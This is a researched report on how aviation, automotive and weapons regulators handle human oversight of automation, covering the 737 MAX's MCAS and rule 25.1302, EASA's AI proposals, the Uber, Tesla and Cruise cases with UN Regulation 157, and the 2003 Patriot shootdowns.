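Under clause (b), controls and information must be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task. The crew must be able to use them in a way that fits the task's urgency, frequency and duration, so a message that takes ten seconds to read might be acceptable in cruise but not during take-off. Where safety depends on it, pilots must also be able to tell how their actions affect the aircraft.

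Clause (c) requires equipment behaviour that matters for operating the aircraft to be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. This means pilots must be able to form a sound mental model of the equipment.

Because even trained people make mistakes, clause (d) requires the equipment, as far as practicable, to help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. It does not cover errors of manual flying skill, or malicious acts, reckless acts and acts under threat of violence.

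A manufacturer cannot meet these requirements just by writing a longer manual. When the aircraft maker Cessna asked how much the flight manual had to contain, the FAA replied that a major function of the rule was to make the installed systems rather than the manual provide the information that crews need.

Boeing welcomed the proposed rule, and none of the commenters opposed it. Cessna warned that such subjective criteria would lead to disagreements between regulators. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, said that very few manufacturers had truly complied with the European version. It pointed out that most projects alter an existing aircraft and often do not have to meet the latest rules. The FAA answered that written criteria would reduce disagreement, and that its existing rules on modified aircraft would determine when 25.1302 applied.

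### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The FAA's advisory circular *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule of the same title. Manufacturers may propose others.

The manufacturer first lists the systems and features that involve the crew, along with each one's intended function and the tasks it gives the pilots. It then rates each feature for novelty, complexity and integration with other systems. An existing system may count as novel if it is used in a new way that changes the pilots' tasks or responsibilities. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which features need extra scrutiny, and the manufacturer draws up a matrix that pairs each feature with each applicable requirement and states how it will show compliance. Novel and complex features require more rigorous evidence. The manufacturer may assume that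 the crew has been trained and checked on the equipment.

This process depends on the first list. If engineers decide that a feature runs in the background and does not involve the crew, it gets no row in the matrix, and nobody tests whether pilots can understand it.

### What MCAS did

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines mounted further forward. In some conditions, these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing addressed this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

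According to the FAA (2020), which reviewed the aircraft before letting it fly again, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, so a full command took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser.

The original version of MCAS had two features that proved disastrous together. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. It also reset itself whenever a pilot used and then released the trim switches. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again by the full amount, regardless of the stabiliser's position. If the pilot only partly corrected each push, the aircraft went further out of trim each time.

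The crews lacked information that would have helped them work this out. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report by an international panel of regulators, describes how Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual during certification. The FAA board that assesses training was therefore not fully aware of the software and could not judge what pilots needed to learn about it. Boeing had intended the "AOA DISAGREE" warning, which showed that the two sensors disagreed, to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

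### The three flights

The sensor fault first produced an MCAS emergency on a Lion Air flight that landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and ran for the rest of the flight. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began commanding the nose down. After several commands, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. He turned the motor back on, the problem returned, and he disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on, trimming by hand.

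The next crew to fly that aircraft, on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, faced the same alerts and asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They countered the automatic commands more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered an expanded version of the "runaway stabilizer" procedure, which told pilots to turn the cutout switches off and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, the instruments showed conflicting readings and a general caution light came on. After the second MCAS command, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed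 nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level.

The switches that stopped MCAS also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, leaving them a hand wheel that gets harder to turn as speed and imbalance increase. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

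### The assumed reaction times

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reports that Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act at once to relieve the extra force on the controls, and follow memorised procedures, without needing exceptional skill.

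Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots' responses for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. It checked the MCAS hazard rating in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but did not simulate the broken sensor, so the pilots in the test felt the nose drop without the stick shaker or the disagreeing instruments. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. The crews on all three flights, including the crew that survived, reacted differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

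The Joint Authorities panel traced the assumed four-second pilot response to FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Manufacturers seem to have treated these times as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. In four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. In the accidents, the first commands ran for nine or ten seconds.

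The panel found no study supporting the four-second figure, and several that contradicted it. In FAA experiments, private pilots could take many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer response times than the guidance allowed, even for events the pilots expected. The panel traced three of the four seconds to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot who knows which fault is coming is likely to respond faster than a crew on a routine flight, and the difference grows as automation becomes more reliable, because pilots have less reason to watch it.

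The procedure that saved the first Lion Air flight was also available to the second, but this is a weak reason to blame the crews, because even the first flight's captain set the switches only after several nose-down commands. A design that needs a crew to pick out the right procedure in seconds, while other alerts point to different procedures, will work with some crews and fail with others. The NTSB recommended that Boeing, and manufacturers of other US airliners, reassess such failures, taking into account every alert that would accompany them. It also recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and standards for systems that help a crew see which action comes first.

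### Whether the rule applied to the MAX

Boeing might have avoided 25.1302 because of when it applied for certification. Manufacturers generally have to meet the rules in force when they apply. Boeing applied for the 737-8 on 27 January 2012 (FAA, 2019), and the FAA adopted 25.1302 in May 2013.

The rule applied to the MAX anyway. The aircraft's certification basis, the list of regulations that it had to meet, includes 25.1302 at amendment 25-137. That is the 2013 rule, which the FAA first published with the wrong number and renumbered in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew; Correction* (2014). The list notes exceptions for about 40 other regulations but none for this one, so on paper the rule covered the whole aircraft. According to the Joint Authorities panel, however, it was "only partially applied". Boeing did not identify MCAS as something that had to comply, and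 nobody assessed MCAS against the rule or designed human-factors tests for it.

The rules for derivative aircraft help explain how this happened. A manufacturer updating an existing design has to show compliance for the change and the areas it affects. Boeing submitted each change separately. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they did not count as changed or affected, even though MCAS now used their readings to move the horizontal stabilizer. The MAX also met only part of 25.1322, the newer rule on crew alerts. The panel argued that 25.1302 could not have covered the whole cockpit, because the two rules depend on each other.

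Section 25.1302 was on the list of rules for the MAX, but Boeing failed to apply it to MCAS, the system that mattered most, and the derivative process made the omission easy to miss. The panel accepted that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they classed the MAX as a derivative. It also found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through disconnected groups, and had very few human-factors experts on its certification staff.

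Measured against the four clauses, the original design looks weak on every one:

| Clause | Requirement | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The crew get the information their tasks need | The operating manual did not describe it, and the sensor-disagreement alert often did not work |
| (b) | The crew can see the effects of their own actions | Releasing the trim switch allowed another nose-down command five seconds later, which pilots had no clear way of knowing |
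| (c) | Behaviour is predictable, and the crew can intervene | One bad sensor produced repeated commands, and the switches that stopped them also removed electric trim |
| (d) | The design helps the crew manage likely errors | Small shortfalls in correcting each command added up |

An assessment at the time might not have reached this conclusion. If Boeing had tested MCAS against 25.1302 in the same simulator set-up, without the sensor fault, the pilots would probably have coped and the system would have passed. The rule would have helped only if the test had also included a realistic failure.

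*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that the missing "AOA DISAGREE" alert violated clause (b) and three other rules. The FAA held that the missing alert was not an unsafe condition in itself, and said it required the alert after the accidents because the new checklists relied on it. The missing alert seems a weaker basis for alleging a violation than the behaviour of MCAS, since a crew who knew that two sensors disagreed would still not have known that MCAS was moving the tail in response to one of them.

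### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight and a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light comes on. MCAS makes one nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and cannot make another until the angle has fallen. A further limit ensures that the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. Boeing also made the "AOA DISAGREE" alert standard, revised the emergency checklists and added training.

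These changes removed most of the need for pilots to understand MCAS in an emergency. The FAA judged that the repeated nose-down commands had added by far the most to the crews' workload. It found that a trained crew could manage the same sensor failure without those commands.

This time Boeing assessed MCAS under 25.1302 and used airline pilots. Four crews, three American and one foreign, flew realistic scenarios in a simulator without being told what to do. Each crew flew at least four of the seven scenarios, which included a vane sheared off just after take-off and a sensor reading 40 degrees wrong. FAA human-factors specialists helped plan the sessions, and European and Canadian regulators observed. The tests included the kind of failure that the original simulations had left out, but four crews are too few to show how often crews would make mistakes.

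The FAA also tested a suggestion from foreign regulators that pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, an electrical cut-off switch on a cockpit panel. This would have given crews more control, but the trial showed that they could not do it safely. In 42 test cases, FAA crews eventually reached the right breaker, but they were not properly strapped in when they did, and the task took too much attention from flying. One pilot had to leave his seat. Another case involved a pilot pulling the wrong breaker, which stopped the shaking but caused other faults that were hard to notice at once.

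### Changes in law and guidance

The investigators disagreed about how to certify updated versions of existing aircraft. The Joint Authorities panel wanted regulators to assess every change at the level of the whole aircraft, including its crew, and to decide when an old design could no longer support modern safety rules. A special committee that reviewed FAA certification called the overall system effective and, according to Claims Journal (2020), saw no value in certifying updated designs like the MAX as if they were completely new.

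In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress continued to allow derivative airliners but tightened the conditions. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, summarizes the Act's main provisions. The Act required the FAA to write regulations calling for a safety assessment of each significant change to a derivative airliner, covering effects on the whole aircraft and realistic pilot response times. It also ordered an expert review of assumptions about pilots. Once regulations based on that review exist, the FAA may not certify a new or updated airliner unless the manufacturer has based the pilot response times it assumes on tests, analysis or other technical evidence. Evaluations must also use pilots of varying experience from airlines that expect to fly the aircraft.

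Guidance followed more slowly. In December 2022 the FAA published draft guidance on safety assessments, meant to align with Europe's. GAMA reported in May 2023 that there was still no official guidance on how to check a manufacturer's assumptions about crew behaviour. It proposed that industry develop the methods, including one for measuring realistic response times, and suggested that an FAA circular could later refer to them. That would give the work to the people who know the systems best, but it would also let manufacturers influence how their own assumptions are checked, after Boeing's had proved wrong.

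Section 25.1302 itself did not change. The text in force in August 2026 is the one that the FAA adopted in 2013.

### EASA's proposals for AI

MCAS was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds. European regulators are now writing requirements for aviation software that learns its behaviour from data. In November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness". EASA presents them as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the regulations for particular parts of aviation. The first proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it, and it cannot take effect in those areas without the second.

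EASA's series of concept papers classifies AI by how people and the system share the work. In EASA (2026), the announcement of the proposed third issue, Level 1 covers assistance to a human, and Level 2 covers cooperation and collaboration between the human and the system. Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise from elsewhere or not be present at all. A tool that suggests a diversion airport and leaves the choice to the captain would be Level 1. The third issue also extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error. Comments on it closed on 12 August 2026.

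The second issue, from 2024, treats explanation as two separate tasks. The people operating the system should get clear explanations, with as much detail as the task calls for and in time to act on them. Engineers need enough insight into a trained model to develop and approve it, and investigators need recorded data that shows what it did. The part for operators closely resembles clause (b) of 25.1302. The part for engineers has no counterpart there, because regulators writing the cockpit rule could assume that a manufacturer knew how its own equipment worked.

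Human oversight also changes with the level. At Level 1, a pilot can check a suggestion against the weather and the fuel and reject it. At Level 2, the pilot may have to supervise actions that the system has already begun, which is roughly what the MAX crews had to do. At Level 3 without a human present, safety has to come from limits built into the system and from people who monitor it from outside.

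### Whether cockpit rules already solve the problem

The case for relying on the existing rules is partly sound. Section 25.1302 applies to equipment of any kind, so an AI system that confused trained pilots would violate it just as a badly designed dial would. Compliance depends on how the equipment behaves when a crew uses it, so regulators can apply the rule without settling whether anyone can explain a neural network. The MAX supports this approach. Engineers could read MCAS line by line, but that did not help pilots who did not know what it would do.

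Boeing accepted 25.1302 for the MAX but did not apply it to the software that most needed checking. A manufacturer could do the same with an AI component that it regards as working in the background, so AI systems need at least a firmer check on which components the compliance matrix includes.

Unlike MCAS, a trained model can give a bad answer when every part is working, because the situation differs from its training data in a way nobody noticed. Boeing and the FAA built their seven test scenarios from an analysis of how parts could fail, such as a vane breaking off or a computer sending a wrong command. That kind of analysis will not find a trained model's errors when nothing is broken, and a few crews in a simulator are unlikely to meet them. EASA's requirements for engineers, which cover how developers build and check a model, address this gap. "Predictable" in clause (c) would then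 have to mean that the model behaves consistently across the conditions in which the manufacturer has shown it to work, and that the crew can tell when the aircraft is outside those conditions.

Clause (c) also assumes a trained crew in their seats who can intervene. It leaves out passengers and people on the ground, who may be the only humans affected by the decisions of a Level 3 aircraft with no pilot.

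## Automated cars: telling drivers who is in control

Pilots train on each type of aircraft before they fly it, and the FAA's cockpit rule assumes that training. Car makers have to design for anyone with a driving licence, including someone who has just rented an unfamiliar car.

SAE International, a standards body, publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may attend to something else, but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over in the area or on the kind of road its maker designed it for. From the driver's seat, Levels 2 and 3 can look the same, because in both the wheel turns by itself and the car slows for traffic.

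Drivers can easily mistake which mode an automated car is in, an error called mode confusion. A driver may think the car is steering when it is only holding its speed, or may think it is handling all hazards when that is still the driver's job. Even a driver who knows the mode needs time to take back control. Someone who has been reading has to look up, understand the traffic and act, so the car must alert the driver to take over well before it reaches a situation it cannot handle.

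### What the Uber test car registered in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car struck and killed her. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the software's log and a camera that faced the operator.

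| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Nothing yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
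| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | No alert; looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | A collision it cannot avoid within its braking limits | Hears a warning sound |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record, it usually predicted that she would stay put or travel along the lane she was in, although she was walking steadily towards the car's path.

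Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard when there was no danger. When avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than a set limit, the software held off for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber gave the operator no signal that this delay had begun. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its limits, the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact. The car therefore relied on the operator for emergency braking, but the first audible alert came when it was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

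A tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement, and nothing on it had required the operator's attention for the previous 19 minutes. A better display might not have saved Herzberg, though, because the operator's phone was streaming a television show and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

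An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come only about 0.2 seconds before she looked up on her own. To be useful, it would have had to sound several seconds earlier, while the software was still changing its classification of the object. Alerts at that stage would probably have caused frequent false alarms on ordinary streets.

The operator knew that the software was driving and that her job was to supervise it. She had completed three weeks of training and had ridden the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with supervising a machine that usually works, and blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the operator pleaded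 guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes were off because Uber and Volvo thought they would interfere with the test system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In 17, its brakes would have avoided the collision without the driver's help, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic because the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that a simple automatic backup would have done more good than any message to the operator.

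### Autopilot and the December 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with a steering function called Autosteer. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles with Autopilot on. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It set aside several hundred, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was unclear.

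NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 111 crashes that look like mode confusion in the strict sense. The driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but cruise control stayed on, and the driver apparently did not notice that the car was no longer keeping its lane. The agency examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused steering assistance while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all.

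In a larger group of 211 crashes, 13 of them fatal, the Tesla drove into a vehicle, person or object in its path. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, so the checks were too weak for a system that would operate in so many conditions. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

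NHTSA based its finding about Autopilot on how many of the crashes an attentive driver could have avoided. It did not rely on crash rates, because Tesla's own crash count has large gaps. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The analysis therefore does not show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it.

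Tesla disagreed with the analysis but issued a recall on 12 December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars, and fixed them with a software update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, the first of the update's five parts addressed mode confusion. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, and with this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also cancelled the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably. Other parts enlarged the warnings on some models, tightened driver monitoring and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the monitoring.

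In cars already on the road, however, the single-pull setting was off by default, and drivers could switch it on and off while driving. Drivers who don't know they are prone to mode confusion have little reason to look for a menu item that prevents it. By May 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that had the update, including five after an accidental override. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The agency opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, about 99%, but this figure doesn't measure whether the update worked.

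NHTSA also criticised the name, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) provides some evidence for this, from a survey of more than 2,000 drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Drivers were told the names of Level 2 systems but not the makers, and 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, against 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. The survey covered drivers in general, and Tesla owners may understand the system better.

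California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla then stopped using the name in its marketing in the state, avoiding a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla has since sued to overturn the decision, arguing that the department never proved that consumers were confused. electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026) also reports that Tesla stopped supplying basic Autopilot on new cars in North America in January 2026. Buyers who want the car to steer itself must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is more capable but still Level 2.

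Driver inattention remains a problem. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* describes a congressman's September 2026 letter that cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

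### UN Regulation 157: displays, takeover and the recorder

Most car-making countries outside North America approve new models under shared UN regulations. Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021, was the first to let a car take over the driving task from the driver. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130 km/h.

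The driver must be able to see which mode the car is in. While the system is active, the car must show a text message or a standard symbol and give a signal the driver can notice without looking straight at it, such as a lit section of the steering wheel rim. The manufacturer must also prevent drivers from switching the system off by accident and ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system turns off. Autopilot stopped steering but kept the cruise control on without the driver noticing, which a car that met these requirements could not do.

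When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. The request combines a picture of hands on a steering wheel with a sound or a vibration, and becomes more insistent within four seconds. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops at once, but the regulation cannot require this of a phone. The system must also check throughout the drive that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and request a takeover if it no longer detects them.

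The car keeps driving during the request. If the driver does not respond, it carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. It should not normally brake harder than 4 m/s². The distances below assume that the car holds its speed for those ten seconds and then brakes at that rate.

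| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 16.7 | 36.1 |
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | about 200 m | about 525 m |

At the higher speed, the car needs more than half a kilometre. It can easily allow that distance before a motorway exit, which is on its map, and the regulation requires it to make the request early enough to stop before any such planned event. But if the sensors detect a fallen load 200 metres ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach it in about five and a half seconds, which is too little time to rely on the driver. The system has to brake or steer by itself, so the regulation also requires an emergency manoeuvre.

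Few cars have had such systems, so most of the evidence on whether ten seconds is enough comes from simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph, sometimes with nothing to do and sometimes reading a magazine. The car prompted them to take over when there was no danger. The median time to do so was about 4.6 seconds without the magazine and about 6.1 seconds with it, but the slowest person without the magazine took almost 26 seconds and the slowest reader about 21. Ten seconds would therefore be enough for most drivers, but the car must be able to stay safe when a driver takes longer.

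These drivers had no reason to hurry, and people respond faster in an emergency. But speed alone is a poor measure of a good takeover, because a driver whose hands are on the wheel may still not know what is in the next lane. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but drove worse, because they had less time to look around.

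Regulation 157 also requires a recorder that shows who was in control. It stores the date and time of events such as activation, deactivation, a takeover request, the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision, with the reason for some of them. The data must survive a severe crash. It records much less than the "ethical black box" that roboticists have proposed, because it does not show why the software acted as it did. The recorder would settle who was in control in a case like Fairfield, where investigators at first had only the driver's account.

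### Crash reports and the Cruise case

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that companies testing automated cars be required to submit safety self-assessments, and NHTSA (2020) quoted this recommendation in its reply. The Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in June 2021 instead requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It covers both Level 2 systems and cars that drive themselves. Companies originally had to report serious crashes within one day, but a 2025 amendment extended the deadline to five days.

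The order has given investigators cases they would otherwise have missed. Of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot review, 510 came from reports made under it. NHTSA (2026) relied on such reports again when it stepped up an investigation of whether Full Self-Driving warns drivers properly in poor visibility. But NHTSA often depends on the company's own account of a crash, and the public may not see that account. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had been standing still in live lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons from the published reports.

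An accident involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, showed the danger of this dependence. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull out of traffic, as its designers intended after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

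Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Staff had planned to let the officials see it in the full video, but a poor internet connection hampered the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

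Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. Cruise had recorded everything, and the recordings eventually showed what had happened, but the company did not tell regulators the most important fact in words.

### New rules, and what is left when nobody drives

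In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel text is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel text requires a safety management system, testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and a documented argument that the car can do the whole driving task safely. Manufacturers must also monitor the cars and report on them after deployment. Much of the transparency thus shifts from what the dashboard shows the driver to what the manufacturer documents for the regulator. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*,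 welcomed the rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a car with government authorisation to drive itself is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is on. That protection ends when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out, so whether the driver could notice the request matters legally as well as for design. The Act also covers issues raised in the disputes over Cruise and Autopilot. It is a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and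 4 cars, which also covers interaction with the driver, takes effect in July 2027.

The United States wrote its safety standards for cars with drivers, and in September 2026 a dispute began over how they apply to driverless cars. Tesla had started a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opening Probe Against Tesla Cybercab Over Lack Of Manual Controls* (2026), Tesla certified that the car meets every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit to examine how far that certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply. The UN forum avoided this problem by amending about 90 regulations to suit automated vehicles, including designs without driver controls.

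A car with no driver no longer has to display its mode or request a takeover, and mode confusion in its usual form disappears. Passengers still need to know where the car is going, how to make it stop and how to reach a person who can help. People outside need information too, because a police officer who waves the car down has to know that nobody inside can respond, and pedestrians can no longer make eye contact with a driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN experts had settled the questions of user roles and monitoring passengers by June 2026, but were still working on marker lamps to show others that a car is driving itself.

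The fallback manoeuvre also changes when a car has no driver. Regulation 157 treats stopping as the safe response when a driver does not respond, but a person in the seat can still overrule it. In San Francisco, the manoeuvre meant to make the car safer injured the woman further, and nobody was in the seat who might have heard her. The sensors and the staff who monitor a driverless car remotely have to detect what a person at the wheel would have noticed.

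## Autonomous weapons: the demand for understandable and explainable systems

Like Uber's test car, the American Patriot air defence system relied on human operators to catch its mistakes. Its radar and software detect incoming aircraft and missiles, classify them and guide interceptors towards them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. American officials who reviewed the incidents partly blamed crews who had learned to trust the software.

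### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait fired on a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The jet had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and the crew, who thought the missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide. The board considered the software's criteria for such missiles too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and covered false alarms too little.

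A day later, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at it and hit a Patriot radar, injuring nobody. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that the crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile on their screen. An officer told them to make the launchers ready, but nobody gave an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as it could. If that account is right, the unit made the same kind of error as the Tesla drivers who did not notice that Autosteer had switched off.

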